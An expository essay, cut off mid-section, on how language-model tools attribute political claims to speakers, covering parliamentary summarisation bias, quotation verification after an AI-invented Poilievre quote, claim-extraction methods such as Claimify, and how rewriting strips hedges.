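"Adams's party thinks the loan was a mistake" needs different evidence from "Adams thinks the loan was a mistake". A vote, an official statement or a speech by someone authorized to speak for the party would support the claim about the party, but one member saying "we" may not.

Some tools attribute views to groups by design. ParliamentRAG, a search tool for the Italian Chamber of Deputies, answers questions about where the ten parliamentary groups stand on an issue. Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari (2026), in *Who Speaks Matters*, wanted to stop the most talkative deputies from dominating the answers. Their system therefore gives each deputy an authority score for the topic:

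authority = 0.25 × committees + 0.25 × speeches + 0.20 × bills + 0.15 × profession + 0.10 × education + 0.05 × office

Each term measures how closely that part of the deputy's record fits the question. The highest scorer in each group, among the deputies whose speeches the search found, becomes the group's "expert", and the answer conveys the group's position mainly through that person.

The formula doesn't measure agreement with the group. A deputy who has sat on the justice committee for years and opposes the party's justice reform could score highest and be quoted to represent the party on it. The evaluation would probably not have caught this, because neither of its two tests checked whether the person quoted represented the group. The first measured how many groups were quoted. On 15 topics, the system quoted someone from 97% of the groups on average, against 95% for Google's NotebookLM.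 In the second, six experts rated the answers on qualities such as clarity, balance and choice of sources.

Politicians also change parties. ParliamentRAG stores the dates of each membership and, when it scores a deputy, counts only what the deputy did in their current group. A tool that stored only current party labels would attribute a defector's old statements to their new party, which may have opposed those statements at the time.

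### Checking a summary speaker by speaker

Long debates add another source of error because language models tend to use material in the middle of a long input less than material near the start or end. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested whether this and other biases affect how summaries treat individual members of the European Parliament.

The researchers used 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006. They needed both the original multilingual transcripts and English versions, and the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations. Five models summarised the debates: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model used four methods on both versions of every debate, which produced 2,000 summaries.

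The researchers couldn't rely on standard scores to judge these summaries, and they used a toy debate to show why. John supports spending more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks the proposal is a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. They scored four summaries of this debate with two common measures. ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with the source. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs it with the most similar word in the other text. Its *precision* is the average similarity for the words in the summary, its *recall* is the average for the words in the source, and the usual score combines them:

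F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The fair paraphrase scores lowest on both standard measures. The swapped summary scores well because it still contains "doughnuts", "waste of money" and nearly everything else in the debate. Only the links between names and opinions are wrong, and those make up a small part of the text. A paraphrase changes the words, so almost none of its word pairs match under ROUGE-2.

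The last column shows the researchers' alternative. They gave a finished summary and a speaker's name to another model, Qwen3, which wrote out the issues, position, arguments and proposals that the summary attributed to that person. They then compared this reconstruction with the person's original speech, using BERTScore, and averaged over speakers:

score = (1/n) Σ BERTScore(speechᵢ, reconstructionᵢ)

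If the summary swaps John and Paul, John's reconstruction contains the claim that the proposal is a waste of money, which is a poor match for his speech. If the summary omits Ringo, his reconstruction is empty and scores zero. The other two speakers score about 0.77, so the average is 0.51, as in the table.

The paraphrase now scores above both failures, but only by 0.05 or 0.06, and still 0.21 below the faithful summary. A middling score for a real speech could therefore mean that the summary got the speaker wrong or that it used different words. The method is better suited to comparing groups of speakers than to judging any one attribution.

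To check the reconstruction step, Cunningham and colleagues had four models reconstruct 147 speeches from seven summaries. The resulting scores agreed fairly well, with a correlation of at least 0.74 between each pair of models, so the results probably don't depend on the choice of Qwen3. Three experts also examined Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged them accurate and complete 96% of the time. This shows that Qwen3 could find the information about a person in a summary. The experts didn't check the summaries against the speeches, so the study didn't measure how many speakers were credited with something they hadn't said.

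### Speaking order

A speaker's place in the debate had a larger effect on the score than the language they spoke. The researchers modelled the expected score μ as a curve:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here x runs from 0 at the start of the debate to 1 at the end. When Claude Sonnet 4 summarised a debate all at once, the coefficients were −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. At the midpoint, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, which corresponds to a score of 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.46 at the start and 0.22 at the end.

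The study also tried breaking the task into steps. In the one-stage version, the model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations) and then combined the results. The two-stage version added a step in between, which drew together all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals before the model wrote the final summary. The published coefficients imply these scores for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate:

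| Model | All at once | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

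Using two stages made every model treat speakers more evenly, though partly by lowering the scores of those who spoke first. With Claude Sonnet 4, the score for a speaker in the middle rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while the score for one at the start fell from 0.46 to 0.38. Using a single stage worked well for GPT-5 but made Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favour the last speakers much more strongly than before. When the small models treated speakers evenly, they still represented them all poorly, because they left many out altogether.

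Adding an instruction to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the pattern in any model. With GPT-5, it lowered the scores across the whole debate.

None of the five models is newer than 2025, and GPT-5 already depended much less on speaking order than the others did, so newer models may depend on it less. Du and Khairy and their colleagues tested newer models but didn't measure the effect of speaking order.

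### Language and party

Speakers of languages with less written material online had lower scores. The researchers used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a rough measure of how much of it the models had seen in training. The disadvantage remained with the official English translations, which the researchers had expected to remove it. Summarising in stages brought little or no improvement.

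This result is harder to interpret than the one for speaking order. The Parliament often translated speeches through an intermediate language, so they may have lost some meaning before any model processed them. The comparison also used each speech in its original language, and the model that measured similarity across languages may be weaker in, say, Estonian than in French. The sample contained few speeches in the rarest languages. A lower score for those speakers is a reason to check their records by hand, but it doesn't prove that the summaries of their speeches were less accurate.

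Claude's summaries also represented members of left-of-centre groups more fully than other members. Phi-4's summaries showed the same tilt once the staged method had reduced the effect of speaking order. Before that, they had omitted too many people for any difference between parties to be visible.

Cunningham and colleagues looked at recall and precision separately to find out whether the disadvantaged parties were being left out or misrepresented. Recall is low when little of a person's speech reaches the summary, and precision is low when the summary attributes things to the person that the speech doesn't support. The parties differed mainly in recall, so the problem was mostly omission rather than distortion.

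The researchers assigned a precision of 1 to any speaker the summary omitted, because a summary that leaves someone out contains no false claims about them. That is reasonable, but it lets a model raise its precision by dropping people, which is why an accountability tool also has to track omissions. If a tool captures 80 claims from one party and 50 from another that spoke just as much, the first party has more chances to be caught in an error or proved right. Comparing the two totals would be misleading even if every claim were recorded correctly.

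### When omissions change the picture

Leaving people out can also misrepresent those who remain. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) maps the arguments for and against each provision of a European Parliament resolution, first in the debate and then in summaries by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and each argument from a speech starts with 0.2. Two supporting arguments combine to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. Two opposing arguments have the same combined strength, so a provision with two on each side stays at 0.5. If a summary leaves out both opponents, the provision's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68, and it appears to have support and no opposition.

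Something similar happened when Sonnet and Haiku summarised a debate on globalisation. The provision on continuing a programme of better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary kept six opposing arguments and Haiku's kept one. Haiku's summary also reported what "the consensus seemed to be", attributing to the whole chamber a view that some members had just attacked.

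Across two debates, the summaries preserved whether a provision had net support or net opposition in only 19 to 53% of cases. BERTScore barely distinguished the four summaries, scoring them all between 0.82 and 0.84. The strengths are approximate because Haiku also sorted the arguments, and in a separate test it agreed with human labels only 68% of the time.

### Keeping the name attached

The success of the staged method suggests that a tool should extract claims from each speech separately rather than from a whole debate at once. That suits the European Parliament, where members mostly give prepared speeches that make sense alone, but it is less suitable for a council meeting, where short replies often depend on earlier remarks. On its own, "Yes, in my view" contains no claim to extract, and "I wouldn't go that far" is too ambiguous to interpret reliably.

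A tool could address this by giving the model the preceding turns as context but accepting claims only from the current turn. The software, not the model, could then copy the speaker's name from the transcript's label. ParliamentRAG already handles quotations in a similar way. Its model inserts a placeholder that points to a passage, and the software fills in the words from the official record. With the name fixed in advance, the model couldn't attribute Chen's answer to Baker. It could still misread what Chen was answering, or write Baker's question into a claim by Adams, so the content of each claim would need to be checked separately against the exchange.

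## Exact words, paraphrase and claims rewritten to stand alone

A tool can publish a speaker's exact words, a paraphrase or a claim rewritten to stand alone, and this choice determines how it can check the content of a record. Suppose Adams's remark about the audit came during a debate on road repairs.

| Form | Record of Adams's remark | What it promises the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | "If the audit is right, we may have overpaid, possibly by two million." | Adams said these words in this order. |
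| Paraphrase | Adams said the city might have overpaid, perhaps by two million, if the audit was right. | Adams said something with this meaning. |
| Decontextualized claim | If the audit is right, [the city] may have overpaid [for road repairs], possibly by two million [dollars]. | Adams meant this, including the details in brackets. |

A quotation must keep the speaker's exact words. Readers also expect the surrounding sentences not to change its meaning, though quotation marks can't guarantee that. A paraphrase can change the words but not the content or strength of the statement. A decontextualized claim also adds details the speaker left out. If Adams's "we" meant one committee and not the city, the table attributes a claim to Adams that Adams didn't make, even though every word outside the brackets is Adams's own.

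Putting quotation marks around a fair paraphrase makes it a false quotation. Language models are prone to this error because they generate quotations the same way they generate summaries, and nothing in that process ensures that the quoted words appear in the source.

### A summary printed as a quotation

On 14 April 2026, the New York Times reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority government. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, on members of his party who had defected to Carney's Liberals. Poilievre supposedly said in a speech in March that "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," they should resign that night and run in by-elections the next day.

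Poilievre never said this. According to Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, the Times's Canada bureau chief, who wrote the article, posted about it on the social network Bluesky. On 15 April, a reader called Iris replied that the words didn't appear in any of Poilievre's March speeches. The Times corrected the article on 1 May. A spokesperson said the correction was delayed because the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly.

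In its correction, The Times described the remark as "an A.I.-generated summary of his views" that the AI had turned into a quotation, and said the reporter should have checked it. The Times replaced it with a passage from an April speech in which Poilievre said that when members switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". He did not call the defectors turncoats in that speech, according to the correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces on a technology blog.

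The spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool, which the Times would not name, supplied links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations from it. The reporter therefore had a link to the source, the safeguard most accountability tools rely on, but evidently didn't compare the quotations with the video. The supposed transcript couldn't be used to check the quotations because the same tool had written it.

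The attribution would still have been wrong without the quotation marks. The invented remark is a demand that the defectors resign at once, while the April passage is a proposal to let voters remove them by petition. Poilievre may have called for resignations at another time, but an attributed claim is about what was said on a stated occasion, and the Times got both the month and the words wrong.

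The paper's policy already required journalists to vet the information that went into generative AI and editors to review what came out. Even when people do review the output, they can miss errors. *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a tool that the newspaper group McClatchy uses to rewrite its reporters' articles for different audiences. McClatchy tells staff that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026, the tool produced a Sacramento Bee article about sexual assault allegations in which one sentence conflated the experiences of different accusers. The reporters who wrote the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. McClatchy said only that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement.

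### Real words joined into a false quotation

In September 2024, the Canadian broadcaster CTV misrepresented Poilievre without using a language model. *Conservative leader fights with broadcaster* (Maher, 2024) reports that the network joined several clips of Poilievre into a misleading quote. CTV apologised for what it called an error. The Conservatives thought it was a deliberate attempt to deceive the public, and announced that they would stop giving interviews to CTV's reporters.

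CTV's viewers heard Poilievre's own words in his own voice, but the clips falsely appeared to belong together. Software that edits transcripts can create the same false impression with an ellipsis. It could turn Chen's remarks into "The mayor took a bribe. I've seen … evidence of that." All the words are Chen's, in their original order, but the quotation now accuses the mayor.

### How often AI assistants get quotations wrong

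Public broadcasters have measured how often AI assistants alter or invent quotations when they answer questions about the news. In December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and told them to use its articles where possible. Its journalists found eight quotations that differed from the cited BBC article or didn't appear in it.

The BBC's February 2025 summary gives this as 13% of quotations, but that figure comes from dividing eight quotations by the 62 *answers* that contained quotations from the BBC. An answer can include several quotations, so the true share was probably lower.

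The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the same four assistants. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's wording or attribution. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted people least often.

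Some of these errors resemble the one in the Times. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as describing Donald Trump's measures as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the journalist who checked the answer thought ChatGPT had probably taken the phrase from them and presented a reporter's paraphrase as Trudeau's exact words.

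Perplexity changed a British union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", which would pass as a paraphrase but softens the tone. The European Parliament said of Turkey that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity wrote that they "remain unmet". That fails even as a paraphrase, because it replaces a refusal to bargain with a judgement about Turkey's progress. In another answer, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". Ukraine's economy minister had said those words, and the article that ChatGPT cited attributed them correctly.

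These rates don't transfer directly to accountability tools, because the assistants had to find their own sources on the web, whereas a claim extractor receives the transcript. The EBU also tested free versions from May and June 2025, and assistants were already improving. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with any significant accuracy problem fell from 31% in the first study to 25% in the second. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results the following July, when it reported the EBU's demand that AI companies answer for the accuracy of AI-generated news.

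### Searching the transcript for the words

The simplest check on a quotation is to search for it in the transcript. Software converts both texts to lower case, strips the punctuation and looks for the quoted words as an unbroken sequence. If it doesn't find them, it withholds the quotation.

This test would have stopped the Poilievre quotation, if the transcript didn't come from the tool that wrote the quotation. It would also catch Trudeau's "stupid trade war" and most splices, because the joined words don't appear together in the source.

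Developers may be tempted to accept near matches, since transcripts contain mistakes and people often tidy up speech when they quote it. A common way to score a near match is to count the words that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / words in the original

This score is a poor guide to meaning. In the BBC study, Perplexity altered a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne. It changed "funny" to "loving", added "always" and moved "forever" one place along, which makes four edits in 21 words and a similarity of 0.81. Removing "no" from Chen's "I've seen no evidence of that" takes one edit in six words and scores 0.83. A threshold strict enough to reject the altered tribute could still accept a quotation that reverses what Chen said. An exact match is the safer requirement, with a person deciding what to do about the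 failures. (American libel law is more lenient and asks whether an alteration materially changed the meaning.)

Exact matching can also accept misleading quotations. "The mayor took a bribe" passes because Chen said those exact words in that order. Requiring whole sentences would restore "People keep telling me", but not the next sentence, in which Chen says there is no evidence. A tool can show readers the surrounding sentences, but a string search can't determine how many a fair quotation needs.

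A match also shows only that the words appear somewhere in the transcript. The remark attributed to Zelensky would pass a search of the whole article but fail a search of his own words, so the tool should search only the turns of the person it names. This check still depends on the speaker labels and the transcription. If the speech recognizer dropped Chen's "no", the false quotation would match the transcript exactly.

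A tool can avoid invented words if software copies each quotation from the source, as ParliamentRAG does. The model still determines where each quotation starts and ends, so it can leave out context.

### How Claimify rewrites a sentence

A rewritten claim is supposed to differ from the original wording, so a tool has to compare meanings instead of strings. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* introduced Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research for extracting claims, and a set of tests for the results. Claimify takes a question and a written answer, splits the answer into sentences and has a language model process each sentence along with some of the surrounding text.

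In the selection stage, the model discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and trims any unverifiable parts from the rest. With speech, this trimming could remove a phrase such as "in my view" and so strengthen the claim.

The model then looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", the people, the policy and the year are all unclear. Grammar can also leave it unclear whose view a sentence expresses. In one of the researchers' examples, John emphasized the support he had received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have made the point about mentorship, or the writer may have added it.

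For each ambiguity, the model assesses whether readers who had the context would probably agree on one meaning. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. Otherwise, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Claimify would probably drop Adams's "I wouldn't go that far", since readers could disagree about how much of Chen's allegation Adams was rejecting.

Finally, the model splits the clarified sentence into separate claims and can put anything it inferred from the context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The bracketed details are the least reliable part of a claim, so an accountability tool should keep the brackets when it publishes claims.

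### Three tests of an extracted claim

The researchers tested Claimify for entailment, coverage and decontextualization. A source *entails* a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is. *Coverage* measures whether the claims include all the verifiable information in the source and leave out the rest.

The researchers doubted that people could judge consistently whether a claim has enough context, so they evaluated decontextualization by measuring whether the missing context would affect a fact-check. Suppose John Smith defends government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and a tool records that "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim is easy to understand on its own, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and mark it false, even though it correctly describes what he said on the podcast.

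To detect such cases, a model writes a second version of each claim, *C*max, with as much context as possible. Software then searches the web for evidence on each version separately. The original claim fails if the two versions get conflicting verdicts, or if evidence supports both but the evidence for the original doesn't support *C*max.

The researchers compared Claimify with three earlier extraction methods, running all four on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The coverage column gives the share of individual details each method handled correctly, by including verifiable ones or leaving out unverifiable ones. The last column uses evidence from Google.

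| Method | Claims tested for entailment | Entailed | Coverage | Passed the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 76.9% | 78.4% |

A high entailment rate doesn't mean that a system has captured most of the verifiable details in a source. Nearly all of VeriScore's claims followed from the source, but it captured only 56% of those details. Claimify captured 88% with about the same entailment rate.

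The 99% figure is less precise than it looks, because a language model did the grading. When the researchers labelled 80 claims themselves, they disagreed with the model on five, or about 6%, which is several times the 1% failure rate the model found for Claimify. The gap between Claimify and DnD is probably real, but the grader isn't accurate enough to show whether Claimify's true failure rate is 1% or 3%.

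Claimify's weakest result was on the context test, which about one in five of its claims failed. The other methods did slightly worse. In a politician's track record, a claim that fails this test could count against them because a fact-checker found evidence about something else. Claimify's most distinctive feature is that it can abstain, but the researchers didn't measure how often it was right to do so.

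### Why conversation is harder

All these results come from 396 answers that Microsoft's Copilot wrote to questions on a wide range of topics. The researchers suggested political speeches as a possible next test. Council meetings differ from Copilot answers, which each have one author who writes mostly in full sentences and tries to answer the question. In a meeting, several speakers interrupt one another, answer in fragments and avoid questions.

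Having several speakers also undermines the entailment test. The grader compared each claim with the sentence, its context and the question together, which is reasonable when the whole answer has one author. But suppose Chen says, "The stadium loan was illegal," and Adams replies, "It was a mistake." The claim that the illegal loan was a mistake follows from the two remarks combined, so it could pass the test, but it would be false to attribute it to Adams, who didn't call the loan illegal.

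A claim may follow from one person's words without that person having asserted it. Suppose Adams says that the council approved every contract on a list. If one of those contracts went to a firm owned by the mayor's brother, it follows that the council gave work to the mayor's brother, but Adams may not have known who owned the firm. Recording that Adams said the council gave the brother work would turn a routine remark into an allegation. The test for attributing a claim to a speaker should be whether the speaker's own turn, understood in context, commits the speaker to it.

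### Claims extracted from political tweets

Models often go beyond what a person said. In an October 2026 study, *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, University of Edinburgh researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 list the main claims in batches of 30 tweets and identify tweets that made each claim. The tweets were about the 2020 US presidential election and the 2022 football World Cup. The researchers then checked 24 batches (720 tweets) by hand.

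*Precision* was the share of tweet-claim pairs that were correct, and *recall* was the share of claims found by a human annotator that the model also found.

| Measure | US election | World Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 88% | 87% |
| Recall, exact matches only | 29% | 23% |
| Recall, including partial matches | 56% | 63% |

Some partial matches were too general. For example, the model wrote that the media was biased against Qatar, where the annotator had written that it was biased against the Qatar World Cup. Only 3% of the annotator's election claims and 7% of the World Cup claims had a more general match. But if the claim were attributed to a politician, such a change would turn a complaint about coverage of one event into one about the treatment of a whole country.

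Most of the incorrect pairings were extrapolations, in which the model recorded something the tweet implied or assumed. From "FIFA is to be blamed for enabling situations like this", it extracted "FIFA is corrupt", which is a much stronger charge. The prompt may have encouraged this by instructing the model to remove supporting details and, when a tweet described an event, to extract the broader judgement that the event would support. The model also took some sarcasm literally and attributed some quotations to the people who tweeted them.

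People can sometimes disagree about whether a tweet makes a claim. Two annotators who judged the same election pairings had an agreement score of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The precision figures are therefore approximate.

These errors do little harm to the researchers' goal, which was to catalogue the claims in circulation. Every claim the model listed was correctly matched to at least one tweet in its batch, so it never invented a claim. The researchers recommend using the method to discover claims, not to measure how common they are. An accountability tool needs higher precision because it attributes each claim to a named person, and at this level of precision about one in eight of those attributions would be wrong.

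Grouping similar tweets didn't help with that problem. In the main experiment, each batch held tweets on a similar topic from one online community, such as Trump supporters. The researchers had expected this shared context to help the model interpret individual tweets. When they mixed the tweets at random instead, recall fell to 48% for the election and 51% for the World Cup, but precision rose by one or two percentage points, to 89% for both. They suspect that grouping like-minded people makes the model extrapolate more. The gain in precision is small, but it is a reason to be careful about what context a tool supplies. The preceding turns can show what a politician meant by "it", but speeches by party colleagues might lead a model to fill in the party's usual position.

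## Hedges, conditions and evasive answers

To record a claim at the right strength, a tool has to distinguish several degrees of commitment. These remarks all concern the same overpayment:

| Form | Remark | What the speaker stands behind |
|---|---|---|
| X | "We overpaid." | The city overpaid. |
| Probably X | "We probably overpaid." | Overpayment is more likely than not. |
| X may be so | "We may have overpaid." | Overpayment is possible. |
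| If Y then X | "If the audit is right, we overpaid." | A correct audit would mean that the city overpaid. |
| I've heard X | "I've heard we overpaid." | Someone said that the city overpaid. |
| Is X so? | "Did we overpay?" | Nothing, if the question is sincere. |

The top three rows form a clear order. The next two are harder to rank, because a speaker can be certain that a correct audit would mean overpayment but have no idea whether the audit is correct. "I've heard" commits the speaker to the claim that a report exists, and perhaps to nothing else. Speakers also combine these forms. Adams said, "If the audit is right, we may have overpaid, possibly by two million," which means that overpayment is only possible even if the audit is correct.

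### What a hedge applies to

Adams's condition and "may" both weaken the claim that the city overpaid, while "possibly" applies only to the amount. Without "possibly", Adams would still be unsure whether the city overpaid, but would be saying that any overpayment was two million. A tool therefore can't treat the three hedges as interchangeable and keep only one.

*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) uses separate labels for a speaker's confidence, the hedging words and the precision of any amounts. One example is a sentence about a grant of "up to NIS 4,000". The speaker doesn't doubt that the grant exists, and "up to" only limits its size.

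People also hedge to be polite. Adams might be certain that the city overpaid but say that it "may" have, to spare a colleague who signed the contract. Adams could use the same words out of real doubt, so a tool should keep "may" and not guess what Adams thinks. "May" can also give permission, as in "You may enter", an example from *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction* (2021). "The contractor may charge overtime" could be a guess about the contractor's plans or a firm statement of what the contract allows.

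### Why extraction removes hedges

Developers want extracted claims to be short, just as they want short notes from AI assistants that record past conversations. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) points out that every target developers set for these assistants favours dropping words that don't carry the answer, including hedges. It cites a set of labelled notes in which 55% of those based on conversational hearsay no longer indicated how reliable the claim was, compared with 7% of those based on business email. Council debate is more like conversation than business email.

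Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two commercial note-keeping products on ten invented cases, each containing a hedged remark. Both products turned the remark into a flat fact every time, while a system that stored each turn word for word always kept the hedge. The test was small and both products used the same extraction model, but the comparison shows that the rewriting removed the hedges.

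Claims also have to be easy to check, which favours simple sentences. The prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026) requires single declarative sentences and splits "A because B" into two claims, A and B. It also tells the model to preserve modality (words such as "may" that mark possibility or intention), but the system enforces this with a list of 27 reporting verbs, such as "claimed" and "warned". Adams's sentence contains no reporting verb, so the check would not detect the loss of "may".

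Fact-checking also encourages dropping hedges, because definite statements are easier to confirm or refute. An auditor can do either with "the city overpaid by two million", but almost no result would refute "the city may have overpaid". The parliamentary annotation scheme treats a statement as more worth checking when its quantity is more exact. A selector built on that assumption would rank Adams's claim higher without "possibly".

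Sometimes the hedge is in a different sentence from the claim. If Adams opens with "I've only skimmed the audit" and gives a figure from it ten minutes later, a tool that works sentence by sentence will treat the figure as a flat assertion. Spoken hedges also differ from written ones. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, summaries contained fewer conversational hedges than the transcripts but more formal ones. A developer who checked only for words like "may" could conclude that the summaries were more cautious than the transcripts.

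### How often rewriting changes the strength of a claim

The best measurements come from science and medicine, where writers choose their hedges carefully. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion, all of which could happen to a council member's remarks:

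- Dropping a quantity, so that "some contractors overcharged us" becomes "contractors overcharge".
- Moving from past to present, so that "the lane closure cut accidents" becomes "lane closures cut accidents".
- Turning a finding into advice, so that "the bridge failed its inspection" becomes "the bridge should close".

The share of texts with a broad conclusion was 26 to 73 percentage points higher among summaries by the three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3) than among the originals. Claude models did best, with differences between −1 and 20 points. For a set of medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary.

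Those models date from March 2025 or earlier, and a broad conclusion isn't quite the same thing as a confident one. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured confidence directly. They had models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty, without knowing which was the original. Their measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites that were more or less certain than the source:

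| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When the scientific source was uncertain, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty in 50 to 75% of cases. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of the news rewrites, a lower rate than Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, slightly more than the nano version.

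Some of these changes were so slight that people disagreed about them. The 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs had an agreement score of only 0.25. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual did, so the overall rates are more trustworthy than the judgment of any one sentence.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40% after five rounds. In science, most of the change came in the first round. An accountability tool that extracts a claim, rewrites it to stand alone and then summarises a set of claims gives a model at least three chances to drop the hedge.

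### Preserving and testing strength

Telling models to preserve certainty helps, but not enough. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompt: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the certainty. Distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With the certainty instruction, the models raised and lowered certainty about equally often. At these rates, a politician's claims would seem neither too certain nor too tentative on average, but about four in ten would still express the wrong degree of certainty.

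Developers can't rely on lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but certainty distortion rose in every model that Belem and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so a developer would have to test the effect on political speech.

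A stricter check after the rewrite could catch many dropped hedges. *TriQua* (2026) has a model compare each claim with the entire source and reject any that omits an "if", a "might" or a word like "some". This would block "Adams said the city overpaid", and could also catch a claim that left out Adams's earlier admission of having only skimmed the audit.

An entailment check can catch a dropped hedge but not an invented one. If Adams says flatly that the city overpaid, it follows that the city may have overpaid, so a record with an invented "may" would pass. That record understates what Adams claimed and is as false as one that drops a real hedge. A tool has to check both that the source supports the claim and that the two are equally strong.

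*Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, measures how many uncertain statements a rewrite keeps and, separately, how many of those keep the same level of uncertainty. A single accuracy score would mix the two. Suppose council members make 100 hedged claims, and a tool records 60 of them, 45 at the right strength. It has kept 60% of the claims, and 75% of those have the right strength. A tool could raise the second figure to 100% by discarding every claim with a difficult hedge, so developers need to report both.

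### Recording a belief that is false

Models can confuse whether a speaker believes something with whether it is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that asks, in effect, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, even if X is false.

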